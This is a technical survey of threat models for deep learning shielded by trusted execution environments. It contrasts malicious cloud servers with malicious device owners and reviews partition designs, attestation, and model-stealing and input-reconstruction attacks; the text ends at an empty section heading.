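# Threat models for TEE-shielded deep learning: a malicious cloud server versus a malicious user device

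## Background: trusted hardware, untrusted GPUs and why networks are split between them

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer. The rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read or change the code and data inside it. TEE-shielded deep learning runs some or all of a neural network inside a TEE to keep secrets from whoever operates the machine. The secret may be a medical scan that a hospital sends to a cloud service, or the trained network itself, when a company ships it to customers' phones.

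Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but not while a neural network is using it. The network multiplies its inputs by its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and a processor normally needs both unencrypted to do that. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that the computer cannot read, but they are slow and can require a lot of network traffic. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) compared one such system, Gazelle, with a plain TEE on a small image classifier of eight layers. Gazelle took 3.5 seconds and 300 MB of traffic per image. The TEE processed 450 images a second, but its users have to trust the chip maker.

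### What a TEE isolates, and from whom

The usual definition of a trusted execution environment (TEE) comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. It requires that outsiders be unable to view or alter the data in use, or to alter the running code. Outsiders include other programs, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer), administrators, the service provider and the owner of the hardware. Together they make up the host, meaning everything on the machine outside the TEE and whoever controls it.

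TEEs come in four main forms:

- Intel SGX isolates part of a single program, an enclave, from everything else on the machine, including the rest of that program.
- Arm TrustZone splits the processor into a normal world for the everyday operating system and apps and a small secure world. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2021), secure software can reach the memory of both worlds and normal software only its own.
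- Intel TDX and AMD SEV isolate a whole virtual machine, which Intel contrasts with SGX's protection of single applications; programs can run in such a confidential virtual machine without modification.
- NVIDIA's GPUs have offered a confidential mode since the Hopper generation, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes, and it extends the protected area from the processor to the graphics card.

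SGX and confidential virtual machines rely on encrypted memory for isolation. The processor decrypts data as it reads them from the memory chips and encrypts the results when it writes them back, using a key that no software on the host can obtain. The GPU mode also needs a TEE on the main processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* explains that the two encrypt and authenticate everything that passes between them, although the first such card, the H100, leaves its on-board memory unencrypted.

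The next generation closes that gap, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that NVIDIA has published some of the software but kept most of the design closed, so outsiders can check only part of this.

The trusted hardware a designer can use depends on whose machine it is. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that manufacturers now reserve their confidential-computing features for servers, though earlier generations of SGX also reached consumer machines. Consumer graphics cards have no confidential mode. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the June 2024 price of an H100, which has one, at about $30,000, against less than $2,000 for a consumer GeForce RTX 4090. A design for phones or home computers therefore has to work with a small TEE on the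 main processor and a GPU that the owner can inspect.

No TEE prevents every attack. For example, the host can always switch the machine off. The Consortium counts anyone with physical access as an outsider, but it excludes long or invasive physical attacks, such as putting a chip under an electron microscope. It also assumes that there are no exploitable side channels, which are signals such as timing or power use that reveal what the TEE is computing. Li and colleagues also exclude side channels and physical attacks, and assume that whatever happens inside the TEE is secure.

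### Attestation

A hospital about to send a scan to a remote server cannot see which program will receive it or whether the server has a TEE. The hospital can check both through attestation, which has three steps.

1. The hardware measures the code. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, shows how this works on the latest version of AMD's SEV. As each page of memory goes into the new virtual machine, the firmware updates a running fingerprint, D ← Hash(D ‖ page ‖ metadata), where ‖ means "joined to". A change to any page changes the final value.
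2. The hardware signs the measurement. AMD's chips derive the signing key from a secret unique to the chip and from the version numbers of the firmware, and AMD issues a certificate for that key. The signature thus ties the report to a genuine chip and to a particular firmware version.
3. The remote party checks the signature and the certificates, compares the measurement with the value it expects, and only then releases its secret, which may be an input, a set of weights or a decryption key.

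The remote party sends a fresh challenge, which the signed report must contain, so that the host cannot replay an old report. The program in the TEE also creates a key pair and puts a fingerprint of the public key into the report. The remote party can then encrypt its secret to that key, so a host that passes on a genuine report still cannot read the secret.

The program usually arrives unencrypted, so any weights packed into it would be readable before the TEE started. ANSSI therefore insists that secrets be loaded only after a successful check. The agency also warns that the measurement covers the memory loaded at launch and can miss code added later.

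TrustZone does not itself provide measurement and remote attestation, so ANSSI leaves it out of its paper. Li and colleagues assume that a model owner can remotely verify that the private part of a model is in the TEE of a user's device. On a TrustZone device, this verification requires something beyond TrustZone.

### Linear and non-linear layers

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and for a TEE the important difference is between linear and non-linear ones. A linear layer multiplies its input x, a list of m numbers, by an m × n matrix of weights W to give n outputs, y = xW. This takes m × n multiplications, or about 16.8 million when m and n are both 4,096. The non-linear step that follows is often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and needs only 4,096 comparisons.

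Convolutions, the main layers of image networks, are linear too. They apply one small set of weights at every position in the image, so they have few weights relative to the arithmetic they require. VGG16, an image-recognition network and common test case, has 138.4 million weights, but only 14.7 million are in its convolutions. The rest are in its last three layers, which are ordinary matrix products. Tramèr and Boneh found that the non-linear steps took about 1.5% of VGG16's computation on a single processor thread. Matrix multiplication also dominates the computation in large language models.

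Linear layers are also easier to hand to an untrusted machine because a linear function f satisfies f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). A TEE can therefore add a value b to an input a and later subtract f(b) from the result. This doesn't work for ReLU, since ReLU(−3 + 5) is 2 but ReLU(−3) + ReLU(5) is 5.

### Why early designs split the network

The simplest design puts the entire network in the TEE. Tramèr and Boneh tried this with an SGX enclave on a desktop processor and compared it with an unprotected NVIDIA TITAN XP graphics card. On MobileNet, a network built for weak devices, the enclave processed 16 images a second and the GPU processed 900, or 56 times as many. Memory limits slowed larger networks further. SGX processors of the time reserved 128 MB for protected use, but VGG16 needed about 500 MB, so the enclave had to keep swapping encrypted data in and out. Running several threads brought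 little or no gain.

Later papers often quote this result as a slowdown of up to 50 times. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites it as the reason why shielding a whole model on a user's device is impractical, and Li and colleagues repeat it. But the figure compares one thread of a desktop processor with a powerful GPU, and MobileNet's 4.2 million weights fit easily into 128 MB, so most of the gap in that test must come from the missing GPU, with encryption itself adding far less.

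*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss of only 1–3% on recent servers for well-configured inference (running a trained model) with the GPU inside the protected area. A cloud operator with such hardware no longer has to split a network for speed.

Ordinary devices still have much the same constraints that early designers faced. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that language models are split on users' machines because a TEE on the main processor cannot match a GPU at multiplying matrices, and the device's owner can access the available GPU. On the least powerful devices, the limit is memory. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) deals with microcontrollers whose secure memory is tens of kilobytes, too little for even a compact network.

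### Where to cut

A partition divides the network into a part that runs in the TEE and a part that runs on the untrusted GPU. Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A single-point partition cuts the network once, and the intermediate values at the cut pass from one side to the other. A multi-point partition cuts it in many places, most often with the linear layers on the GPU and the non-linear ones in the TEE.

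Single-point designs are easy to build, and most systems before 2021 took this form, but the choice of cut varies widely. Serdab, a cloud design, keeps the first layers in the TEE, where the values still resemble the user's input. DarkneTZ, a design for user devices, keeps the last layers there because its designers found that they reveal the most about the training data. Both choices rest on experiments. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has formally proved that the values at the cut are harmless, and that it is hard even to define what a long list of such numbers reveals.

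With a multi-point partition, the GPU performs only linear operations, so the TEE can disguise the data it sends out and undo the disguise afterwards. However, this requires a lot of traffic between the two. In Slalom, which sends every linear layer to the GPU, a single VGG16 inference transfers more than 50 MB. This much traffic is tolerable inside one machine but would be prohibitive over a network. The host can also read any values that cross between the TEE and the GPU, unless the TEE has disguised them first.

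### What an attacker sees and wants

An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and intermediate values, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A classifier might output confidence scores ("cat, 83%; dog, 12%") or only the label ("cat"), which reveals less. Designs for user devices commonly assume label-only output. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps covering eight tasks and found that all of them returned only the label. This supports the assumption for apps of this type, but less so for chatbots, because each reply is a long series of outputs from the model.

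Three attacks recur in this literature:

- Model stealing copies a model's weights or trains a substitute that behaves like it.
- Membership inference works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.
- Input reconstruction recovers what a user submitted from the network's intermediate values.

How hard it is to steal a model depends largely on the attacker's access to it. Zhang and colleagues note that a white-box attacker needs very few queries, whereas a black-box attacker typically needs tens of thousands and gets a less accurate copy. Designers of partitions for user devices therefore try to reduce the device owner's access from white-box to black-box, with only labels returned. At best, a partition is as secure as a TEE that holds the entire model and returns only labels, and even those labels leak some information.

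A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they control and what must stay secret. In the cloud-server threat model, the attacker runs the remote server, and the user's data must stay secret. In the user-device threat model, the attacker owns the device that runs the network, and the model must stay secret.

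## Who attacks, what they control and what must be protected

A cloud operator and a device owner each control the whole host, including the GPU and its traffic with the TEE. The operator often already has the model but lacks the user's data, while the device owner already has the data but lacks the model.

| | Cloud-server threat model | User-device threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the host | A cloud operator, at a distance from the user | The user, on a phone, laptop or office computer |
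| Who owns the secret | The user | The model owner |
| What must stay secret | The input, and sometimes the answer | The weights, and whatever they reveal about the training data |
| What the adversary sees | Everything outside the TEE, often including the weights | Everything outside the TEE, plus every input and every answer |
| Whether the adversary chooses the inputs | Not the victim's, though an operator can pose as a customer and send its own | Yes, freely |
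| What counts as success | Learning anything about the user's input, or passing off a wrong result | Learning more about the weights than the answers reveal |
| What designs usually leave out | Hiding the model from the operator, side channels, refusal of service | Hiding the input, leaks through the answers, side channels and physical attacks |
| Examples | Slalom, Serdab | DarkneTZ |

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes the user-device case for large language models. A provider places its model on a device that the adversary fully controls. The adversary can read, intercept and alter whatever passes between the TEE and the GPU, and knows the whole protection scheme except for the secret keys inside the TEE. The provider wants model confidentiality and integrity, but does not aim to protect input privacy.

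This adversary also knows the network's architecture, meaning the type, size and arrangement of its layers. Li and colleagues likewise assume that an attacker can work out the architecture, or an equivalent one, from public information and the exposed part of the model. In both papers, model confidentiality therefore covers the weights but not the architecture.

### Slalom's formal goals

Tramèr and Boneh give the cloud-server goals a precise form. A client sends an input x to a server, which evaluates a network F and returns an answer. They define these properties:

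- Integrity: whatever the server does, the client accepts a wrong answer with probability less than t, where t is a small number. The client may also abort, so a server can still refuse to answer.
- Input privacy: for any two inputs x and x′, no feasible computation by the server can tell a session with x from a session with x′.
- Model privacy towards the server: for any two networks F and F′, the server cannot tell which one it is helping to run. This matters when the client supplies the model.
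- Model privacy towards the client: the client learns no more about F than the answer y = F(x) reveals.

Input privacy in this sense is a strong requirement. Even if the server knows that a hospital's next scan is one of two images, it must learn nothing about which one the hospital sent. When the server has F, the answer must also stay hidden, because a server that learned the answer was "tumour" could rule out every input that F labels "healthy". A partition that keeps only the first layers in the TEE fails this requirement, because the GPU finishes the computation and the host can read the label.

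If the model F is kept private from clients, the server could use a different network for each one, and every answer would still be correct for some network. Tramèr and Boneh therefore also require the server to commit to one network in advance and to convince each client that the answers come from it. In Slalom, the TEE sends the client a commitment to F, which anyone can verify, together with the answer.

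They also compare Slalom with other schemes, including two simple ones that run the whole network in one place. The first four columns of verdicts below come from their comparison, and the last follows from where each scheme keeps the weights.

| Scheme | Integrity | Input privacy | Model hidden from the server | Model hidden from a remote client | Model hidden from a client who runs the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
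| Whole network in the TEE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole network on a GPU, no TEE | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Slalom | Yes | Yes, after a preparation phase | No | Yes | No |

The unprotected GPU has no security features and hides the model from the client only because the client is remote. A customer of an ordinary web service sends a picture and gets an answer, but never has access to the memory that holds the weights.

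Slalom hides the model from the client for the same reason. Its host must have the weight matrices because it multiplies masked inputs by them. Tramèr and Boneh say that Slalom does not try to hide the weights from the untrusted processor, and they recommend it for cases where the model belongs to the server or is public. Even in the cloud, a customer who used Slalom to run a private model on a rented server would reveal that model to the operator.

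If a company put Slalom on a client's phone, the client would become the host. The phone's owner could read the weights of every linear layer from memory, even before submitting an input. Slalom's proofs would still hold, but they would guarantee only that the GPU's traffic does not reveal the input to the owner, who supplied it. Schlögl and Böhme (2020) also point out in *eNNclave* that Slalom's method cannot protect a model's parameters when the model runs offline on the client's machine. A TEE that holds the whole network avoids this problem because it isolates the weights from any host.

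### Why input privacy drops out on the user's device

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) disguises a model's weights so that the GPU on a user's device can compute with them. It explicitly excludes input privacy, because the device's owner owns the data and the entire computation stays on the device. Li and colleagues reason the same way, and add that the user has a motive to steal the model.

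The argument holds only if the data belong to the device's owner, no information about them leaves the device, and the owner controls the host. Hiding the input from the host would then mean hiding it from the person who supplied it.

Designs that don't keep the user's input private can save work, but they may be unsafe in other settings. SOTER, a design for devices outside the model owner's control, multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number before sending them to the GPU. Saini and colleagues note that the GPU receives the layer's input in plain form. This doesn't harm a device owner, but on a cloud server the operator could read the user's data. Slalom has the reverse problem on a phone, where the user could read the model's weights.

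The user's control of the device also makes attacks on the model easier, partly because the user can choose the inputs, including the values that the GPU passes to the TEE in the middle of the network. Li and colleagues give the example of a TEE that shields a linear layer but not its inputs and outputs. An attacker can collect input-output pairs and solve for the weights.

An attacker who can choose a layer's inputs and see its outputs can easily recover its weights. If the layer computes y = xW, an input of 1 followed by zeros returns the first row of W, and moving the 1 one place to the right returns the next row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the attacker needs 4,096 inputs to read all 16.8 million weights. A cloud operator who already has W would gain nothing from this attack.

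The user also has plenty of time, but papers differ on how many queries the attacker can make. Mao and colleagues allow any number of queries with any inputs. Zhang and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, limit the attacker to fewer queries than 1% of the size of the training set, which means fewer than 500 for a model trained on 50,000 images.

This limit is hard to justify for a device that works offline, unless something on the device counts the queries. Schlögl and Böhme acknowledge that a model owner who moves a service offline can no longer meter its use. They suggest that counters inside the TEE, or a server that signs each input, could restore metering, but they do not build either. Without a counter, the device's owner can make 50,000 queries in about 14 hours at one query a second. The need for tens of thousands of queries is therefore much less of an obstacle to black-box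 stealing on such a device than the 1% limit suggests.

Most designers, including Mao and colleagues, accept that the model's outputs leak some information. Returning only a label limits this leak. Schlögl and Böhme cite earlier tests in which it cut the accuracy of membership inference attacks from 92% to 66%.

The user also holds the hardware and can open the device, measure its power use or disturb its voltage, but papers on this threat model commonly exclude physical attacks. Li and colleagues argue that such attacks take so much time and effort that they may not be worth the gain. That is plausible for a small image classifier in a phone app, but less convincing for the models Saini and colleagues have in mind, which cost millions of dollars. A thief who extracts the weights from one device also has the model that runs on every other device of the same kind.

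### How 18 published designs divide

The two threat models come from the survey part of a paper by Li and colleagues, which reviews designs that split neural networks between a TEE and a GPU. Either the cloud server is malicious and the user's input needs protection, or the user's device is malicious and the model needs protection. Li and colleagues say they reviewed 17 papers, but their table has 18 rows, seven for single-point partitions and eleven for multi-point ones.

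Two rows name a different kind of adversary. Mo, Haddadi and colleagues (2021), in *PPFL*, distrust the server and the users' devices alike. SOTER's row says that someone may attack an edge device (one close to the user, such as a phone or a camera) without saying that its owner is the attacker. Counted by adversary and by protected asset, the rows divide as follows:

| Adversary in the survey's table | Protected asset | Rows | Designs |
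|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Input (one design adds the answer, another adds integrity) | 8 | Ternary Model Partition, Origami, Shredder, Serdab, Slalom, DarKnight, Goten, 3LegRace |
| Server | Integrity only | 2 | AegisDNN, GINN |
| Server | Model | 1 | eNNclave |
| Device owner | Model | 5 | DarkneTZ, Magnitude, ShadowNet, NNSplitter, MirrorNet |
| Attacker on an edge device | Model and integrity | 1 | SOTER |
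| Server and clients | Model | 1 | PPFL |

Eight designs protect the input. None of them also lists the model as a protected asset, and none is among the five that defend against the device owner. The assumed attacker has mostly shifted over time from the cloud server to the device owner. All three designs from 2018 and 2019 assume an untrusted server, and all three from 2023 assume an untrusted device owner.

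Two of the server rows look wrong. AegisDNN protects self-driving vehicles and robots from an attacker who injects faults, and the survey's own text places it at the edge. The eNNclave entry describes a cloud design that hides the model from the server, but Schlögl and Böhme put their TEE on the client's machine and hide the model from the client.

After both corrections, nine of the 18 designs defend against an untrusted server, six against the device's owner, and two against an outside attacker on an edge device, while PPFL covers both the server and the device. Li and colleagues write that most papers concern the cloud, but with eNNclave reclassified, exactly half do.

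The intended adversary matters when someone tests a design. Zhang and colleagues excluded Slalom, DarKnight and GINN from their experiments because these designs cannot defend a model against stealing. They kept Serdab to represent designs that shield the first layers and attacked it with model stealing, although its purpose is to hide a user's input from a server. A poor result in such a test means that Serdab is the wrong choice for a user's device, but the test does not measure how well Serdab hides inputs in the cloud.

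### Malware on an honest user's device

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of training across many users' devices, defines the adversary on a client device as someone who has root access (full administrative control) "by design or by compromising the device". This includes a phone's owner and a criminal who has infected the phone. Both can read the same memory, but the criminal may want the owner's data, so input privacy becomes a goal again.

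*Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020) is designed to protect the secrets of both a user and a model vendor on one phone, with speech recognition as the example. The user wants to keep their recordings, transcript and voice characteristics private and to prevent anyone from linking their sessions. The vendor wants to keep the model's architecture and weights secret and to stop users from bypassing the licence check. The adversary controls all the ordinary software on the phone, including the operating system, but cannot attack the hardware.

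A TEE alone does not protect the recordings. If the operating system handles the microphone, malware can copy the speech before the TEE receives it. Bayerl and colleagues point out that Intel SGX has no secure channel from an enclave to a microphone or camera. They therefore used Arm TrustZone, which can reserve a microphone for the secure world, and combined it with SANCTUARY, a system that creates isolated enclaves on Arm processors. The system works in three phases:

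1. The phone loads an enclave and measures its code. Both the user and the vendor receive an attestation report, and the vendor then sends the model in encrypted form.
2. The vendor sends the decryption key to the enclave. A vendor whose customer has stopped paying can withhold the key.
3. The secure world reads the microphone and passes the speech directly to the enclave, which runs the whole model and returns the text.

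On a development board similar to a phone, the protected program took 387 milliseconds to process 100 one-second recordings, compared with 379 without protection, and accuracy was 75% in both cases. These times exclude the microphone, though Bayerl and colleagues estimate that each switch to the secure world adds about 0.3 milliseconds. The model was about 49 kB and recognised ten spoken words. The test shows that one TEE can protect both parties' secrets with little slowdown when the model fits inside it, but not whether the same is true of a model that needs a GPU.

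Partitions for user devices do not protect the input from malware. DarkneTZ and eNNclave both run the first layers outside the TEE, where malware can read the input directly. This is acceptable if the only adversary is the device's owner.

Input privacy also matters again when part of the computation leaves the device, because the remote operator does not own the user's data. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review, describes Hybridtee, which runs the more sensitive parts of a model in a TEE on the phone and the rest in a TEE on a remote machine. It is designed to protect both the model and the user's data.

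### A model owner who never receives the data

The survey's mistake about eNNclave may come from that paper's terminology. Schlögl and Böhme use "server" for the party that trained the model and owns its parameters, and "client" for the party that has data to classify. The server sends the model to the client once, and the client then does the computation offline.

The threat model includes two attackers. A malicious client owns the machine, controls everything outside the enclave and wants to learn the secret parameters faster than queries alone would allow. A malicious server wants to misuse the client's data. It cannot do so, because the client and server communicate only before the client has any data to classify. Even a dishonest enclave program cannot send the data out, because the client controls everything around the enclave.

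One of their examples is spam filtering. The provider treats its filter as intellectual property, and its customers do not want the provider to see their email. Running the filter on the customers' own machines keeps their email private without any cryptography, so the TEE has to protect only the filter.

In the other example, a company installs face recognition on its employees' laptops. The likely attacker is a thief, and the secret is what the model's parameters reveal about the employees' faces. The company therefore wants to hide the parameters to protect the people in the training data, and the model's commercial value hardly matters.

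### Distrust on both sides

PPFL also aims to protect training data, but in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send their updated weights to a server. The server combines the updates into a new global model and sends it back for the next round. The raw data never leaves the devices, but the weights can still reveal something about that data.

Mo and colleagues consider two adversaries, the server's owner and the users of the devices. The owner receives each device's update separately and can subtract the global model from it to get the change that one user's data caused. The owner can sometimes reconstruct the data from that change. Reconstruction works best on the early layers and when the update comes from fewer than eight examples. Device users, whose own data is at risk, can also be attackers. They see only combined models, but they receive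 a new one every round, and a series of these models can reveal properties of other users' data.

PPFL keeps the layers being trained inside TEEs, using Intel SGX on the server and TrustZone on the devices. TEEs on phones are small, just 16 MiB on one development board, so the devices train one layer or a small block at a time. Li and colleagues list the model as the protected asset, which correctly describes the method, but the adversaries in PPFL attack the model only to get the training data.

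Both adversaries are "honest but curious". They may have root access, but they run the training procedure correctly and only try to learn from what they see. This is a generous assumption about someone with full control of a machine. Mo and colleagues also consider a server that stops forwarding data to its TEE, and conclude that it could halt the training but would learn nothing by doing so.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) drops the assumption that the adversary follows the protocol, and lets it corrupt the server or some of the devices and deviate in any way. For example, in a scheme where each device adds random noise to protect everyone's privacy, an attacker who controls many devices can leave out their noise, so the honest users have less protection than they think.

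### Three parties in one cloud service

Commercial AI services often separate roles that the two basic threat models combine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties: the model owner, who trained or adapted the model; the data owner, who submits inputs and receives outputs; and the service provider, who runs the machines. For example, a hospital, as the data owner, might use one company's language model on another company's cloud.

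The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the data owner and the service provider, and the data owner wants to hide the inputs and outputs from the other two parties. The service provider has no secret of its own to protect here, but wants to assure its customers that it cannot read theirs. For confidentiality, each party treats the others as threats.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat data confidentiality and model confidentiality as separate goals, and a system can achieve either one without the other. For example, if the provider decrypts each request on arrival and passes it to the TEE unencrypted, the weights can stay secret, but the provider can read every request. To protect the requests as well, the user's software has to encrypt them after attestation so that only the TEE can decrypt them.

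The weights arrive encrypted, and a key-management service releases the key to the TEE after attestation. If the provider operates that service, it may be able to obtain the key and decrypt the weights. The model owner can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine, but must then build and secure it.

The same approach extends to a model that runs on a customer's own premises. The customer is then both the data owner and the host, so the user-device threat model applies, but on server hardware. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the model owner may need to be prevented from reading the weights directly.

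With several parties, it also matters who writes and compiles the program inside the TEE. The program handles the user's data and the model's weights unencrypted, and attestation proves only which program is running. A program built by the model owner alone might copy the user's data, and one built by the provider alone might leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the parties inspect the source code and use a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. Each party can then check that the program identified in the attestation report was compiled from the source it inspected.

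## What a malicious server learns from a network's intermediate values

Attestation and encryption protect a hospital's scan until it reaches the TEE. In a single-point partition that shields the first layers, the scan's privacy depends on how much the cloud operator can infer from the values the TEE passes to the GPU.

### One request through a split network

Call the scan x and the function that the first layers compute Φ. A request takes four steps:

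1. The hospital encrypts x and sends it to the server, where only the TEE can decrypt it.
2. The TEE runs the first layers and gets the intermediate values z = Φ(x).
3. The TEE passes z to the GPU unencrypted, because the GPU has to compute with it. The operator can copy z at this point.
4. The GPU runs the remaining layers, and the host returns the answer to the hospital.

To reconstruct the scan, the operator has to recover x from z. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) divides the known methods into optimisation-based and learning-based ones.

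In an optimisation attack, the operator looks for an image whose intermediate values match the copied ones. It starts from an arbitrary image x′, computes Φ(x′), and adjusts x′ step by step to reduce

‖Φ(x′) − z‖² + λR(x′).

The first term is the distance between the two sets of values. R is large for images that look unnatural, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ greatly, and λ sets how much R counts. The operator needs the weights of the first layers for this attack, and it often has them.

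A learning attack does not need the network's weights. The server operator poses as a customer, submits its own images and copies the intermediate values that each one produces. It then trains a second network, a decoder, to turn those values back into images. The decoder can then reconstruct another customer's image from its intermediate values in a single pass.

Narra, Lin and colleagues (2019) built such a decoder to test Origami, the design they present in *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments*. They used a conditional generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The generator receives z and produces an image. The discriminator receives z and either the real image or the generated one, and has to tell whether the image is real. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce images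 that are both realistic and consistent with z. Training on a public set of 50,000 photographs with a single graphics card took nearly seven days for the values after the second layer and about a day and a half for those after the seventh.

They scored the results by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images in a way that approximates human vision. The score is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. A low score means the attack did not recover the picture as a whole, but the operator may want much less than the whole picture. For example, a blurred reconstruction of a scan could score poorly and still show a large tumour.

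### Designs that left the later layers exposed

In an image network, the early layers respond to edges, corners and contours, so their output still looks like the input. Later layers respond to whole objects, and their output is not visually recognizable. Three designs from 2018 to 2020 relied on this difference to shield the early layers in a TEE and leave the rest to the GPU, but they used different methods to choose where to split the network.

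*YerbaBuena* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a method called Ternary Model Partition, which divides a classifier into three parts: the first layers, the remaining layers, and the list that maps class numbers to names such as "sports car". The first layers and the list go into an SGX enclave, and the remaining layers run outside it.

To choose the cut, Gu and colleagues measured how recognisable each layer's output was. A layer of an image network produces many small pictures, called channels. They gave each channel to a separate, accurate classifier and compared its class probabilities q with the probabilities p that it gave for the original image. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

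D(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. As a benchmark they used a q that gives every class the same probability, as someone who knew nothing about the image would. That scored 3.00 in their example. A cut was acceptable if even the most recognisable channel scored worse than the benchmark at that layer and at every later one.

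By this test, the enclave had to hold 4 of 17 layers in one network (21% of the computation), 3 of 28 in another (11%) and 21 of 306 in a third (30%). The 306-layer network needed so many because some of its layers receive the output of all earlier layers in the same block. The divergence was a safe 5.24 at its fourth layer but fell to 2.27 at the fifth, which also received earlier, more recognisable values.

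Li and colleagues list this design as evaluated against input reconstruction, but Gu and colleagues did not run such an attack. They argued that neither kind of reconstruction attack could start. The weights of the first layers are encrypted outside the enclave, which rules out the optimisation attack. The enclave also rejects any input that a legitimate user's key has not authenticated, so the operator cannot collect pairs of images and intermediate values to train a decoder.

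That argument works for a customer who uploads a private model and is the only one to query it. It fails for a service that anyone can join, because the operator can open an account and query the model too. It also fails if the first layers come from a public model, because the operator can download the same weights. In those cases only the divergence test is left, and a channel that a classifier cannot recognise may still contain enough information for a decoder to reconstruct the input.

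Origami was tested against a reconstruction attack. Its first part works like Slalom, using random masks to hide the data that the GPU receives. The GPU then runs the remaining layers on unmasked data. For VGG16, the first part covers six layers, made up of four of the 13 convolutional layers and two pooling layers, which shrink the image.

Contrary to the designers' expectations, the decoder rebuilt recognisable images from the first and second layers, failed at the third, a pooling layer, and succeeded again at the fourth. From the sixth layer on, its images were unrecognisable, and similarity stayed below 0.2 for every layer after the seventh. Narra and colleagues think that pooling discards spatial relationships and that the next convolutions recover enough of them for a good reconstruction. They therefore accept a cut at a layer only if the decoder fails there and at the next two layers.

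The third layer's output contained information about the image that the decoder failed to recover. The fourth layer computes its output entirely from the third layer's output, so it cannot contain any information about the image that the third layer's output lacks. The decoder could also have missed information at the sixth layer, where the output has 128 channels of 56 by 56 values, or 401,408 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the original colour image.

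Exposing the later layers made Origami modestly faster than Slalom, which masks every linear layer. Origami ran VGG16 12.7 times as fast as an enclave holding the whole network, compared with about 10 times for Slalom. Origami was still about eight times slower than an unprotected GPU.

*Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) considers home security cameras and a cloud or edge provider that returns correct results but wants to keep the footage. Elgamal and Nahrstedt judged that the resolution of a layer's channels mattered most for privacy, and treated a split of the network as private once the channels at that point were smaller than 20 by 20 pixels.

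That threshold came from a test with ten volunteers. Each looked at 25 layer outputs, enlarging them at will, and tried to say which of ten things they showed, such as a cat, a bus or a person. They were always right above 110 by 110 pixels and slightly less accurate at around 30 by 30, but accuracy dropped sharply between 12 by 12 and 18 by 18. The test did not include a reconstruction model, which can combine the exact values of hundreds of channels rather than judge small pictures by eye.

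Serdab's rule is still much stricter than Origami's. VGG16's channels fall below 20 by 20 only after ten of the 13 convolutional layers, so Serdab would shield ten layers where Origami shields four. In two of the networks that Elgamal and Nahrstedt tested, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet, the layers before the threshold took 80% of the running time. This left so little for the GPU that combining it with a single TEE gave GoogLeNet and two other networks a speed-up of at most 1.5 times.

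The better solution was to use two TEEs on different machines. The first encrypts its output for the second, so the operator never sees the values that pass between them and the network can be split at any point. While the second TEE works on one video frame, the first can start on the next. This gave the same three networks a speed-up of 1.8 to 1.95 times. Adding a GPU for the last layers raised the speed-up to between 3.2 and 4.7 times across all five networks, but exposed intermediate values again.

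### Noise at the cut

*Shredder* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2019) adds noise to the intermediate values before the server receives them. It has no TEE, so the user's device runs the first layers and the cloud runs the rest. Unlike the masks in Slalom, the noise stays in the data, and the cloud has to reach the right answer from noisy values. Random noise strong enough to hide the input would usually make the answer wrong, so Shredder learns which noise the network can tolerate.

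The network's weights stay fixed during this process, and only the noise n changes. For intermediate values a and the correct label y, training minimises

−log p(y | a + n) − α Σ|nᵢ|.

The first term is small when the cloud's part of the network still finds the right label. The second term lowers the total as the noise grows, and α sets the balance between accuracy and privacy. Once the accuracy is acceptable, the system fits a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) to the learned noise and records how the noise's elements rank by size. It repeats this to get 20 distributions. For each request, the device picks one distribution at random, draws new values from it, arranges them in the recorded order and adds them to a.

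Mireshghallah and colleagues measured privacy by mutual information, the average number of bits that the transmitted values reveal about the input. Across six networks, the noise reduced mutual information by 62% to 94% and lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points. They report an average reduction of 74.70%, but that is the figure for one network, VGG16, and the six results average about 72%.

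Removing a large percentage of the information can still leave enough to identify someone. In the VGG16 test, the network had to determine the sex of a celebrity in a photograph without revealing who it was. The estimated information fell from 28,732 bits to 7,269, but identifying one of the 24 celebrities in the test takes fewer than five bits. The total does not show whether those bits are among the ones that remain, and Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that an average guarantees nothing to any individual user. When they trained the noise specifically to hide identity, it did so better but removed less information overall.

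### Hiding the answer

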